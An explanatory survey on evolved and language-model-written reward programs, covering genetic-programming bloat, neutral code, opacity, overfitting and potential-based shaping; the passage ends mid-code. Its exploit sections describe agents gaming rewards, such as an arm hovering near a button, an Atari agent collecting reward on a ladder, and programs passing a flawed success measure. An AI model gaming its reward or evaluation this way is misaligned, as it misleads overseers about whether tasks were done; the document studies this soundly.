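# Do evolved reward programs become bloated, opaque or exploitable?

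## What an evolved reward program is and how it can fail

An evolved reward program is code that scores a learning agent's behaviour and was produced by repeated variation and selection. A search procedure generates a batch of candidate programs, trains an agent on each, keeps the programs whose agents did well, and alters them to produce the next batch. Researchers have searched for rewards automatically since the early 1990s, and since 2023 they have used large language models to do much of the writing. The resulting programs often beat hand-written rewards on robotics benchmarks, but it is less clear whether they stay short and readable and still reward what the designer intended. Much of the relevant evidence comes from genetic programming, an older field that mostly evolved other kinds of code, and some comes from language-model searches for code unrelated to rewards, so the findings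 may not apply to reward programs.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The reward that most faithfully describes a task is often the least useful for training. If a robot arm gets 1 for pressing a button and 0 otherwise, an untrained arm can move around for a very long time without pressing it, and until it does, every attempt earns the same 0. Designers therefore add hints, such as a reward for getting closer to the button. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth,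 Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners and found that 92% had arrived at their latest reward by trial and error.

### Two loops

Reward search automates that trial and error by wrapping one loop around another. The inner loop takes a fixed reward program and trains a policy on it. The outer loop measures how well the finished policy does the actual task, credits that score to the reward program, and uses the scores to decide which programs to vary next. The outer score is the program's fitness. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the outer loop its standard formulation, which later authors call the reward design problem:

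$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of reward programs under consideration, A is the learning procedure that turns a program R into a trained policy, and F is the fitness function that grades the policy. The expectation averages over environments and over the luck of training. (In the 2009 version F graded the agent's whole life, including its blunders while learning. Recent work usually grades the trained policy.)

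The agent maximises R and never receives F. The search maximises F regardless of how much R the agent collected, so a reward program that gives a useless policy a high R still scores poorly on F.

A separate R can serve a learner better than F. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a reward copied from fitness is a member of 𝓡, so the best member can never do worse, and it can do much better when the learner has limited time. In one of their experiments, an agent in a six-by-six grid could open two boxes and had to eat the food inside on the next step, before it escaped. Fitness counted meals. In one condition, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best of some 54,000 reward functions also favoured moments when a box was half open, which earned no fitness directly but taught the agent where the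 boxes were and how to open them before any food appeared. (The 2009 Hungry-Thirsty experiment similarly produced a penalty for thirst, although drinking added nothing to fitness.) Other reward functions in the box search led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time and not take the time to eat, so a reward for an intermediate step can replace the task if it is too large.

### How the programs vary

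Genetic programming (GP) stores each program as a tree, with inputs and constants at the leaves and operations at the inner nodes. For example, the reward −d + 0.5·near uses d, the distance in metres from a robot hand to a button, and "near", which is 1 when d is under 0.05 and 0 otherwise. Its tree has six nodes, with a plus sign at the root and two branches, a negation above d and a multiplication above 0.5 and "near". The tree for a second program, 10·press − 0.1·speed, has seven nodes.

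The search first selects parents, most often by tournament, which means drawing a few programs at random and taking the fittest. Only the ranking matters, so a slightly fitter program wins just as a much fitter one would. Crossover then copies one parent and replaces a random branch with a random branch from the other parent. Replacing 0.5·near with 10·press gives −d + 10·press, a sensible reward. Replacing the leaf d with the whole second program gives −(10·press − 0.1·speed) + 0.5·near, which has twelve nodes, penalizes the arm for pressing and rewards it for moving fast. Crossover can produce either one, because it doesn't test whether the result is sensible. The bad programs are weeded out later, based on their fitness. Mutation replaces a random branch with a newly generated one, or changes a single node, such as a plus sign to a multiplication sign.

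A language model replaces the random cut and graft with an informed rewrite, while selection works as before. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern. Its model receives the task description, the environment's source code, the best program so far and a log of how each term of the reward changed during training, and it returns a batch of revised programs. The paper's example edits change a constant, change the form of a term, or add a new term. Such a model is unlikely to penalize pressing when the task is to press. It starts from plausible code, where GP normally starts from random trees, and it can restructure a whole program in one step.

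Language-model reward searches are also smaller than typical GP runs. GP populations usually hold at least 500 programs and run for ten to fifty generations. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of language-model reward search, gave most of its searches 40 programs in total, because each program requires a full training run. Any tendency that takes many generations to build up therefore has far less time to do so. Some classical explanations of program growth also depend on how random crossover works, and most language-model searches no longer use it.

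### A button and its reward program

An invented example makes the failures easier to tell apart. An arm must press a button, and the first reward program is just −d. After several rounds of revision it looks like this:

```
def reward(d, pressed, force):
    r = -min(d, 2.0)         # clip: d never reaches 2 m
    if d < 0.05:
        r += 0.5             # bonus for being near
    if pressed:
        r += 10              # a press ends the episode
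    if force > 50:
        r -= 100             # never fires in the training scenarios
    return r
```

If the hand is 4 cm from the button with 100 steps remaining, each step of hovering earns 0.5 − 0.04 = 0.46, for a total of 46. Pressing immediately earns about 10 (10.5 with the bonus for that last step) and ends the episode. Hovering therefore earns more than pressing immediately whenever at least 23 steps remain. If the policy had the number of remaining steps as an input, it could earn about 56 by hovering for 99 steps and pressing on the last.

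Each line looks reasonable by itself, since being near is good and a press gives twenty times as much reward as a moment of nearness. The fault appears when the rewards are summed over time, and people tend to miss it. Booth and colleagues watched 30 experts design rewards and found that they typically used the reward to rate how good each state and action was, whereas the algorithm adds the rewards up.

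### Bloat, neutral code, opacity and overfitting

Bloat is growth in program size without a matching gain in fitness. If the press term raised the arm's success rate, it is not bloat. The clip and the force penalty are bloat because they made the program longer without changing the success rate.

Those two additions are also neutral code, meaning code that can be removed or changed without affecting fitness. GP researchers call such code an "intron", a term borrowed from genetics. The clip never has any effect, because the hand can never be two metres from the button. A program from Ma and colleagues contains a real clip of this sort, which confines exp(−10 × distance) to the range from 0 to 1, where its value always lies anyway. The force penalty is neutral only because no training scenario involves a force above the limit. If the button jams or a person's hand is in the way, the penalty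 becomes the most important part of the program. A test that deletes code and measures fitness on the training scenarios cannot distinguish the clip from the penalty.

A reward program is opaque when it is hard to tell from the code which behaviour it favours. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines the opposite quality, interpretability, as how easily humans can understand and diagnose a reward function, and notes that a simpler reward may give the learner less detailed feedback. Length contributes to opacity, but a short program can be opaque too. The same printed *Eureka* example has a term named `angular_velocity_penalty`, which applies once an object's spin exceeds 0.5. The formula contains a decaying exponential, so the penalty is largest just above the threshold and shrinks as the object spins faster, from about 0.12 at a speed of 0.6 to about 0.001 at 1.5.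 A reader going by the name would expect faster spin to be penalised more. Some opacity can be removed by rewriting the reward function as a simpler equivalent. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) did this and found the results often much easier to understand, though it focused on rewards learned from human feedback.

Fitness overfitting happens when gains on the scenarios used for selection do not carry over to new ones. Booth and colleagues define it formally in terms of learning contexts, each consisting of a learning algorithm, its settings and an environment. A reward r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁ if some other reward r₂ scores worse than r₁ on D₁ but better across the wider range D. So a reward can overfit to a particular learner as well as to particular environments.

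In the button program, a discount factor of 0.95 shrinks distant bonuses quickly, so a hundred steps of hovering are worth about 9, less than the 10.5 for pressing. At 0.99, the same hovering is worth about 29. A search that trained every policy at 0.95 could measure a high success rate and keep the program. Anyone who reused it at 0.99 would risk an arm that hovers, and would have been better off with a program that lacked the bonus.

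### Exploits against the reward and against the fitness measure

An exploit is a way to score highly without doing what the designer intended. A reward search has two scores, and either can be exploited.

A policy can exploit its reward program. The hovering arm collects a reward of 46 but never presses the button, so its fitness is zero. *SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, proves that in the extreme case, where reaching the goal gives no reward and ends all further reward, hovering outside the goal beats every policy that enters it. Agents can also exploit rewards that are learned rather than written as code. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which a learned reward function rewarded the agent for nearing its goal. Completing the level ended the game, but the agent could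 collect reward repeatedly at the top rung of the ladder, and it stayed there.

An agent can stall because it is exploiting the reward or because it lacks the skill to finish the task. *RDA* (2026), a paper on reward design by language models, includes a training log of an agent that pushes a box almost to its destination and then stays crouched against it. The proximity reward is high and the success reward is zero at every step. This resembles the hovering arm, but an agent too clumsy to push the box the last few centimetres would produce much the same log.

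*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) estimates how often reward functions fail across 20 dexterous manipulation tasks. Agents earned high reward while failing the task with 10.4% of the reward functions from Eureka and 4.7% of those from URDP, another automated method. Reward functions from which the agent learned almost nothing were more than twice as common, at 21.2% and 12.6%. The paper promotes a rival method, so the exact rates deserve some caution, but they suggest that such exploits occur regularly, though in a minority of cases.

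The outer loop offers some protection here, because a policy that collects reward but fails the task lowers its program's fitness. However, it protects only against exploits that policies found during training. If every policy in the search happened to learn to press, the hovering exploit stays in the code without affecting fitness.

A reward program can also win selection by exploiting the fitness measure. Meta-World, a benchmark of robot-arm tasks, counts an episode as a success if its success flag comes on at any step. Under a rule like that, an arm that punches the button scores as well as one that presses it gently. Suppose a mutation of the button program deletes the force penalty, which doesn't lower fitness, and adds a bonus for speed. If the faster arms hit the button more reliably, the new program wins selection. Its policy earns both high reward and high fitness, so comparing the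 two scores doesn't reveal the problem. More search increases the selection pressure toward such programs. Finding the fault takes information from outside the loop, such as a person's observations of the arm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports a real flaw of this kind in a humanoid benchmark, where scripted robots that hopped facing backwards or rocked in place scored about as well as the high-scoring trained policies.

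## The artificial ant: how programs grow in genetic programming

Bloat has by far the longest experimental record of the faults in the button program. Genetic programmers noticed it in the early 1990s and argued about its cause for well over a decade. They mostly evolved programs other than rewards. In the best-known experiments, the program is a policy that steers a simulated ant, and its fitness is measured directly from what the ant does, with no training run in between.

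### The ant with and without selection

The ant lives on a grid of 32 by 32 squares whose edges wrap around. A twisting trail of 89 food pellets, known as the Santa Fe trail, crosses the grid, with gaps between some pellets. The ant can move forward, turn left or turn right. A function called IfFoodAhead runs its first branch if the next square holds food and its second if not, while Prog2 and Prog3 run two or three branches in order. The program repeats until time runs out, and its fitness is the number of pellets the ant ate.

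The three-node program IfFoodAhead(Move, Right) follows the trail as far as the first gap and then turns on the spot until time runs out. Complete solutions are not much longer. In a 2004 tutorial, Langdon reported that programs of only 11 nodes can eat all 89 pellets, and that there are 12 such programs. (The tutorial also warns that the wrap-around edges and the time limit give "dumb" programs high scores, so even this toy task has a fitness measure that can reward the wrong thing.)

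Evolved ant programs become far longer than they need to be. *Fitness Causes Bloat* (Langdon and Poli, 1997) compared ordinary runs with runs in which fitness had no influence on which programs became parents, and traced the growth to selection. This seems odd at first, because selection in these runs depends only on how many pellets the ant eats, not on program length.

Ant programs also grow when mutation replaces crossover, and this growth depends on selection too. *Bloat is Unnatural* (Stringer and Wu, 2004) reports a similar result outside GP, in a genetic algorithm that evolves strings of variable length. The average string became shorter when selection was turned off or based on a property unrelated to length.

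### The size equation

A short calculation shows how selection can lengthen programs without looking at their length. Take a population of N programs, where program i has length ℓᵢ and fitness fᵢ, and write ℓ̄ and f̄ for the two means. Fitness-proportional selection, the simplest kind to analyse, picks program i as a parent with probability fᵢ/(N f̄). The expected length of a parent is the sum of each length times its probability. Subtracting the old mean gives the expected change:

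$$E[\Delta\bar{\ell}] = \frac{1}{N\bar{f}}\sum_i \ell_i f_i - \bar{\ell} = \frac{\overline{\ell f} - \bar{\ell}\,\bar{f}}{\bar{f}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar{f}}$$

Strictly, this is the change from the population to the parents selected from it. It also holds for the children if crossover adds as much code as it removes on average, as standard subtree crossover does. George Price published the general theorem, which applies to any inherited trait, in 1970.

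Suppose three programs have lengths 10, 20 and 30 and fitnesses 1, 1 and 2. The total fitness is 4, so selection picks them with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the expected length of a parent is 2.5 + 5 + 15 = 22.5. The equation gives the same answer. The mean of length times fitness is (10 + 20 + 60)/3 = 30 and the product of the two means is 20 × 4/3 = 26.67, so the covariance is 3.33. Dividing by the mean fitness of 4/3 gives a rise of 2.5, from 20 to 22.5.

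If all three fitnesses were equal, the covariance would be zero and the expected length would stay at 20. If the longest program had a fitness of 1.001 instead of 2, fitness-proportional selection would barely raise the expected length. Tournament selection, however, depends only on fitness rank. With tournaments of two, the longest program wins whenever it takes part, which happens with probability 5/9, and the expected length rises to 23.3 whether the program's fitness advantage is 1 or 0.001. So under tournament selection, a very small benefit from extra code can cause a lot of growth.

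Langdon checked a tournament version of the equation against 50 runs on a curve-fitting task, and the covariance between size and fitness predicted the change in mean size from one generation to the next. But the equation doesn't explain the covariance, so any account of bloat still has to explain why longer programs are fitter, or shorter ones less fit, when the extra code does nothing for the task.

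### Sizes reached in long runs

In the same curve-fitting runs, where programs had to reproduce a sixth-degree polynomial, mean program size rose in most generations, while the best fitness in a representative run stayed the same in most generations. The program trees became about one level deeper per generation. Size rises faster than depth because large evolved trees have roughly the shape of random ones, and a random binary tree with s nodes is on average about √(2πs) levels deep. A tree 100 levels deep would therefore have about 1,600 nodes, and one 200 levels deep about 6,400. If trees deepen at a steady rate, their size should eventually grow with the square of the number of generations.

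In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming* (2000), Langdon tested that prediction up to generation 600. Programs fitting a continuous curve reached the quadratic rate. Growth was slower on the 6-multiplexer, a logic task in which two of the six input bits select one of the other four as the correct output. Fitness on this task is the number of the 64 possible inputs that a program gets right, so ties are common. In some generations every program had the same fitness, so selection could not favor any program over another.

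*Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (Langdon, 2017) later reported much longer runs on the same task. Each generation had 500 programs, and the runs used tournaments of seven to choose parents and crossover, without mutation, to create every child. The first trees were random and at most six levels deep. In the first run, the whole population reached the perfect score of 64 at generation 312, but the trees kept growing, and at generation 5,355 a crossover produced a tree that exceeded the limit of a million nodes.

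Very little of this code did anything. One perfect program at generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected its output. A hundred generations later, a typical tree had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 were effective, and the effective part looked much the same. By generation 4,000, the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but the effective code of the whole population fitted into a pattern of 721 nodes around the root.

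The rest sat beneath what Langdon calls constants. If one input of an AND is 0 in every test case, the AND outputs 0 whatever its other branch computes, so that branch can grow to any size without affecting the output. Constants form easily in deep trees because each operation tends to lose some information from its inputs.

The 64 test cases cover every possible input, so a tool can automatically find the dead code and delete it safely, which makes the program easier to read. This rarely works for reward programs, because code that has no effect in any training scenario, like the button program's force penalty, may still matter elsewhere.

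Langdon and Banzhaf (2019) later returned to the sixth-degree polynomial in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, ran up to a million generations and obtained programs of almost 400 million instructions. In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, the largest programs on that task had more than two billion instructions and were 20,000 levels deep.

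Fitness sometimes improves as programs grow in such runs, so not all of the growth is bloat. *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* (2026) evolved programs written as plain lists of instructions to predict a chaotic time series. The programs reached 4 million instructions over 100,000 generations, and fitness typically improved hundreds of times in the later stages of a run.

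### Protection against damaging crossover

The oldest explanation of bloat is that extra code protects programs from damage by crossover. When a program already works well, a random change is more likely to harm it than improve it. Crossover chooses its cutting point at random, so if only 100 nodes in a tree of 200 affect what the program does, half the cuts land among them. In a tree of 10,000 nodes with the same 100 working nodes, 1% do. Both programs have the same fitness, but the larger one has more children that still work, and these inherit the extra code and spread it through the population.

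The 2017 runs provide good evidence for this. Langdon examined 6,695 children that scored below 64 although both of their parents had perfect scores. A child takes its root, and usually most of its code, from one parent, and in 90% of these failures that parent was smaller than the population average. Small trees lost more offspring, so the average size rose. The padding protected fitness very well. Over the 500 generations after the population first converged, 99.6% of children, or about 498 per generation, differed from the parent that supplied their root only in code beneath a constant. On average, fewer than two of those 498 lost fitness, compared with 0.8 of the remaining two.

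This protection also limits growth. In a population of N programs, each with s nodes and a working core of c nodes, crossover alters a core about N × c/s times per generation, which is less than once when s exceeds N × c. Almost every program then has the same fitness, and mean size drifts up and down at random. If it drifts down far enough, small trees start to fail again and selection restarts the growth.

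For the main runs, with 500 programs and an average core of 497 nodes, Langdon put the limit near 250,000 nodes. Ten test runs of up to 100,000 generations used populations of 50 and no cap on size, which should have put the limit near 25,000. The median of the population's mean size was 42,507, so the estimate was of the right order of magnitude. But the limit is very loose, since the largest tree in each run had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes. By the end, the average had fallen to 6% of that peak or less. The core size used in the estimate also comes from the larger populations, because only two of the ten small ones solved the task.

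Other experiments suggest that protection only partly explains the growth. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* (1999) tested the explanation in a variety of experiments and judged it incomplete. Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Genetic Programming Bloat with Dynamic Fitness*, penalised ants for behaving like their parents, which should have removed much of the advantage of passing on behaviour unchanged. Even large penalties had surprisingly little effect, and the programs grew in every experiment.

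### Removal bias

Dead code tends to sit low in a tree, so dead branches are smaller than the average branch. A crossover that leaves fitness unchanged has usually removed a dead branch. The replacement comes from a random point in another tree, so it is larger on average. If harmless removals average 3 nodes and insertions average 8, the children that keep their parent's fitness are on average 5 nodes longer than the parent. Crossovers that remove large branches would offset this growth, but they more often cut into working code, and selection discards the resulting programs.

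The 2017 runs fit this pattern. Of their 6,695 failed children, 3,428 were smaller than the parent that supplied the root, 2,018 were larger and 1,249 were the same size. Langdon found the effect real but minor, because the change in size during a harmful crossover was tiny compared with the gap between the small parents and the population average. But those populations had already converged on a perfect score, and removal bias may matter more earlier in a run.

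### More long programs at any given fitness

Langdon and Poli favoured an explanation that does not rely on shielding. There are vastly more long programs than short ones, and many of the long ones behave identically to some short one. For example, in the ant program IfFoodAhead(IfFoodAhead(Move, X), Right), the inner test runs only if the outer one has succeeded. The ant has not moved in between, so the inner test also succeeds and X never runs. The program therefore behaves like the three-node ant from earlier, whatever ant program X is. There are 3 choices for X with one node, 18 with three nodes, about 4.2 × 10³⁵ with 50 nodes and about 7.5 × 10⁷³ with 100 nodes.

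Early in a run, selection finds improvements. Later these become rare, and most of the children that survive are only as good as their parents. Most of the equally good programs are long, so if variation samples them without regard to length, it will mostly find long ones. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* also concluded that this was the main cause of bloat.

Long programs are far more numerous than short ones, but their abundance can't be the whole cause of growth. They are still more numerous when every program in a population has the same fitness, yet the size equation then predicts no growth on average. In runs with selection switched off for many generations, Langdon saw mean size rise and fall apparently at random. The abundance of long programs must therefore affect growth through fitness, for instance because a child that loses code fails more often than one that gains some. This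 explanation partly overlaps with protection and removal bias.

The 1997 paper also argued that growth was inherent in a fixed fitness function, which lets a search settle on programs that all score the same. But in one set of dynamic-fitness experiments, Langdon and Poli replaced the fixed trail with randomly generated test cases that kept changing, and the ants' programs still grew. Changing the scenarios during a search therefore does not reliably prevent bloat, even if it reduces overfitting.

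### Crossover bias

Stephen Dignum and Riccardo Poli proposed the most recent of the main explanations in 2007, based on how crossover affects the spread of program sizes. Subtree crossover does not change the average size, but it can cut a tree down to a single leaf or add a large branch to an already large tree. Repeated crossover therefore produces many tiny programs and a few very large ones.

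Poli, Langdon and Dignum (2006), in *On the Limiting Distribution of Program Sizes in Tree-based Genetic Programming*, had worked out the resulting distribution. For trees built from two-branch operations, the share of programs with n operations, and so 2n + 1 nodes, approaches

$$P(n) = (1-2p)\binom{2n+1}{n}(1-p)^{n+1}p^{n}$$

where p depends only on the average size. They could not prove the formula in general, but it matched their simulations closely. In one of these, 100,000 trees started with exactly 31 nodes each and went through 500 generations of crossover without selection. The average drifted slightly, to 27.3 nodes, which corresponds to a p of about 0.397. At that value the formula makes 12% of the programs single leaves and gives 29% of them five nodes or fewer.

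On nearly any real task, a program of five nodes is useless. If selection removes that 29% and draws parents evenly from the rest, the parents average about 37 nodes instead of 27. Crossover produces some tiny programs again, selection removes them, and the average rises a little each generation. This growth requires tiny programs to be worse than larger ones, but it doesn't require dead code. Without selection the growth stops, as it did for the ant.

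The four explanations are compatible, and probably all contribute. The long runs most directly support the protection explanation, at least once a population has converged, but they come from a single logic task. Crossover bias has the firmest mathematical basis and follows naturally from the size equation.

### When a language model rewrites the program

Crossover bias requires subtree crossover or another random operator that frequently produces tiny programs. A language model asked to improve a reward does not return a single constant one time in eight. Removal bias is similarly limited because it requires an operator that replaces branches regardless of their function or length. Neither explanation gives a reason to expect programs to grow in a search like Eureka.

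Dead code could still protect programs that a language model rewrites, but less than it protects GP trees. Language models do break working code, and any program that tends to survive rewriting will leave more descendants. But a dead branch protects a GP tree only because crossover chooses where to cut at random. A model that reads the program can change a specific term however much padding surrounds it, and a longer program may even be easier to misunderstand.

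Long programs are abundant whether or not a search uses crossover. There are countless longer ways to write the reward −d, and nothing in selection favours the short one unless the search penalises length. But the programs a language model writes are far from a random sample of all programs, so counting the possible programs is little help in predicting which ones it will write.

The size equation depends on selection alone, provided that variation neither lengthens nor shortens programs on average. A language model may well do one or the other, and the equation then needs a second term. If rewriting program i changes its length by δᵢ on average, the expected change in mean length is

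$$E[\Delta\bar{\ell}] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\ell, f)}{\bar{f}} + \frac{\overline{f\delta}}{\bar{f}}$$

Suppose a model adds 4 nodes to every program it rewrites. In the three-program example, the mean then rises from 20 to 26.5. Selection accounts for 2.5 of the rise and the model for 4. If all three fitnesses were equal, the mean would still rise to 24. So the central result of the ant experiments, that growth stops when selection stops, need not hold for such a search. A model that tidied code as it rewrote programs would have a negative δ, and could keep programs short even where selection favoured long ones.

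Langdon's first multiplexer run had created about 156,000 programs by the time its population converged, whereas a typical language-model reward search creates about 40. If reward programs grow noticeably in such a short search, the more likely cause is that the model adds code with each rewrite.

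## Neutral code in circuits, software and rewards

Deleting almost any branch of Langdon's multiplexer programs would have left their fitness unchanged. The same is true of several lines of the button program, but for different reasons, and it matters in a reward program why a deletion has no effect on fitness.

If a revision leaves the line `r -= 0.1 * force` below `return r`, the line never runs, in training or anywhere else, because the function has already returned. By contrast, the clip runs at every step without effect, and the force penalty has an effect only outside the training scenarios.

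A coverage tool, which records the lines a program executes, is a poor guide to which neutral code is safe to delete. It lists the stray line and the body of the force penalty as unused, and counts the clip as used. An engineer who deleted everything listed as unused would remove the force penalty, the only piece of neutral code here that could ever change the arm's behaviour.

### Inactive genes in evolved circuits

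Some GP researchers don't regard neutral code as waste. Cartesian genetic programming (CGP), which Julian Miller developed from work on evolving digital circuits, includes it by design. CGP stores a program as a list of numbered nodes, each consisting of a function and the numbers of the inputs or earlier nodes it reads. A few extra numbers at the end of the list specify which nodes supply the program's outputs. A node that no output depends on is inactive, and the computer skips it.

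Miller (2014), in *Cartesian Genetic Programming*, describes a program with two inputs, x and y, and six nodes. One node computes −y. Another adds that value to itself, which gives −2y, but nothing uses the result. A mutation that changes this addition to a multiplication doesn't affect the program's behavior, but the inactive node now computes y². A later mutation that connects an output to this node brings y² into the program in a single step.

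The usual CGP search keeps one parent, makes four mutants, and replaces the parent with a mutant if one is at least as fit. Because the search accepts ties, inactive code keeps changing while fitness stays the same. Researchers call this neutral drift and hope it leads to a program that one more mutation can improve.

Several experiments support the idea. In *Redundancy and computational efficiency in Cartesian genetic programming*, Miller and Smith (2006) found that search worked best with extremely long lists of genes, over 95% of which were inactive. Miller reports that the active part did not bloat on one of the test problems, a circuit that multiplies two-bit numbers. Vassilev and Miller had earlier tried to evolve a three-bit multiplier in 100 runs of 10 million generations, first with neutral mutations allowed and then with them disabled. Miller cites the comparison as evidence that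 Cartesian genetic programming depends on neutral mutations.

Yu and Miller (2001), in *Neutrality and the Evolvability of Boolean Function Landscape*, studied a logic task in which a program must recognise whether an even number of its three inputs are 1. According to the survey *Neutrality in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2011), more runs succeeded as they allowed more neutrality, whatever the mutation rate. They distinguished the explicit neutrality of inactive nodes from the implicit neutrality of code that runs but cancels itself out, such as NOT(NOT x). *Evolving Graphs with Semantic Neutral Drift* (2018) describes a later experiment in which drift in inactive nodes added to the benefits of drift in active code.

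### The dispute over the benefit

Yu and Miller (2002), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks Is Not Hard with Neutrality*, used a harder version of the parity task, with up to 12 inputs and only two operations, XOR and its negation. A program built from these that ignores at least one input gets exactly half the cases right. Every program short of a solution therefore has the same fitness, so selection can't favor one over another. With 12 inputs, about 55% of runs still found a solution within 40,000 programs.

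In *Finding needles in haystacks is harder with neutrality*, Collins (2006) calculated that about 0.0038% of all formulas with up to 100 operations solve the 12-input task, so 40,000 formulas drawn at random should include a solution 78% of the time. A simple random sampler whose programs had no inactive code did better, with an expected success rate above 99.9%. Collins attributed CGP's poor performance to its inactive genes. Typically only about ten nodes in a list of 100 were active, and a solution needs at least 11 operations, so many of the programs CGP tried were too short to work.

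This undermines the needle-in-a-haystack result, but not the whole case for drift. A task without partial credit is an odd test of any evolutionary search. Collins suggested that the same bias towards short programs might help on tasks where small fragments earn some fitness.

Later results are also mixed. The 2011 survey describes a mathematical analysis by Doerr and colleagues, who added a neutral layer of constant fitness to three simple problems. The expected search time rose exponentially on two, but fell from exponential to polynomial on the third, which had two misleading local optima. Milano, Pagliuca and Nolfi (2017) found that the selection scheme also matters. In some searches for digital circuits, competition to survive mutation favoured simple circuits that were robust but hard to improve.

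Poli and Galván-López (2007), in *On the Effects of Bit-Wise Neutrality on Fitness Distance Correlation*, attributed the contradictions partly to how the experiments were designed. Researchers had defined neutrality differently, added it in different ways, and mostly compared success rates on systems too complicated for them to tell what caused the difference. Neutral drift probably helps on some problems and hurts on others.

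Reward searches probably benefit little from neutral drift. Drift needs many trials that each take little compute, while language-model reward searches run only a few that each take a lot. Language models also don't make blind changes to unused code. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) studies where a language model's own tendencies take a program when selection is switched off, and notes that the model's edits, unlike classical neutral moves, need not preserve the program's behaviour.

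### Random edits to ordinary software

Neutral changes are also common in programs that people wrote. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) made random edits to 22 programs, including the search tool grep and the compression tool bzip2. Each edit copied a piece of code to another place, deleted a piece, or swapped two pieces. The team edited only code that the tests executed, and counted variants that compiled to the same machine instructions as one. Even so, 36.8% of the variants passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

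Weak tests explain part of this. On average, 26.7% of variants passed for four sorting programs whose tests covered all of the code, compared with 43.7% for large everyday programs with less complete tests. When the test for a bubble sort program checked only that it compiled and ran without crashing, 84.8% of the variants passed.

Fitness in a reward search is a crude test of a reward program because it depends on how the trained policy behaves, not on the numbers the program returns. Changing the press bonus from 10 to 12 changes the output at every press but might not change what the arm does. The share of neutral edits in reward programs may therefore be well above a third, although random edits to ordinary software are only a rough guide to edits in reward programs.

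Schulte and colleagues examined 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand and found that all still sorted correctly. Only one involved unreachable code. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal variables in ways that didn't matter, and six did extra or redundant work.

Variants that pass the same tests can still behave differently elsewhere. The team planted bugs in 11 programs, generated 5,000 neutral variants of each, and then ran a held-out test. In eight of the programs, at least one variant passed it, so a supposedly neutral edit had fixed the bug. A neutral edit can also break something that the tests don't cover.

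In another experiment, the researchers made up to 250 successive neutral edits to an insertion sort program. The program grew and became more likely to still work after the next edit, much as extra code protects GP trees from crossover. It also became more robust when the researchers rejected any variant longer than the original, so this protection does not always require bloat.

### Scaling and shaping

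Reward code can also be neutral when it changes the reward at almost every step but doesn't change the best policy. The simplest case is scaling. Multiplying every reward by 3 multiplies every policy's return by 3, so the policies keep their order. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is safe only if the agent can't affect how long an episode lasts. In the button task, an extra 0.5 per step would reward the arm for delaying the press.

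Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much larger family. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward. The agent receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and pays back the potential of the state it leaves.

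To see why this is safe, add up the extra reward over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If final states have a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same is true of an episode that never ends if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the γ^T term shrinks to zero. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy, so shaping changes every policy's return from that state by the same amount and doesn't change which policy is best.

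A time limit can break the guarantee if training treats the state in which it stops as final. The term γ^TΦ(s_T) then remains in the sum, so the agent gains by being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

For example, a simplified button task has three states: far, near and pressed. The arm starts far away, pressing the button earns 10 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. "Near" has a potential of 5, and the other two states have a potential of 0. Approaching the button then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward, staying near it subtracts 0.5 per step, and pressing it or backing away subtracts 5. The table compares this with a cruder reward that also adds 4.5 for each approach but never subtracts anything.

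| Behaviour | Return without shaping | With shaping | With a bonus for each approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and press | 9 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Approach, wait one step, press | 8.1 | 8.1 | 12.6 |
| Approach and hover forever | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Approach and back away, forever | 0 | 0 | 23.7 |

Shaping leaves every return unchanged here because the starting state has a potential of 0. If that potential were 2, every figure in the shaping column would fall by 2. With the cruder bonus, the best policy is never to press. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when an agent riding a simulated bicycle was rewarded for progress towards a goal and learned to ride in circles. Ng and colleagues traced several such well-known bugs to bonuses not derived from a potential.

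They also proved that any change to the reward other than scaling and shaping can make a worse policy optimal unless something more is known about the environment. Even so, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used simpler bonuses that don't guarantee the optimal policy stays optimal.

The button program's bonus for being near is one of these. If the bonus were rewritten as a potential of 0.5, with γ at 0.99, the arm would earn 0.495 on arrival and lose 0.005 for each step it hovered, so it would no longer have a reason to hover.

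### Equivalent rewards and limited learners

Two reward programs can therefore look very different and mean the same thing. These two describe the three-state task:

```
def plain(near, next_near, pressed):
    return 10 if pressed else 0

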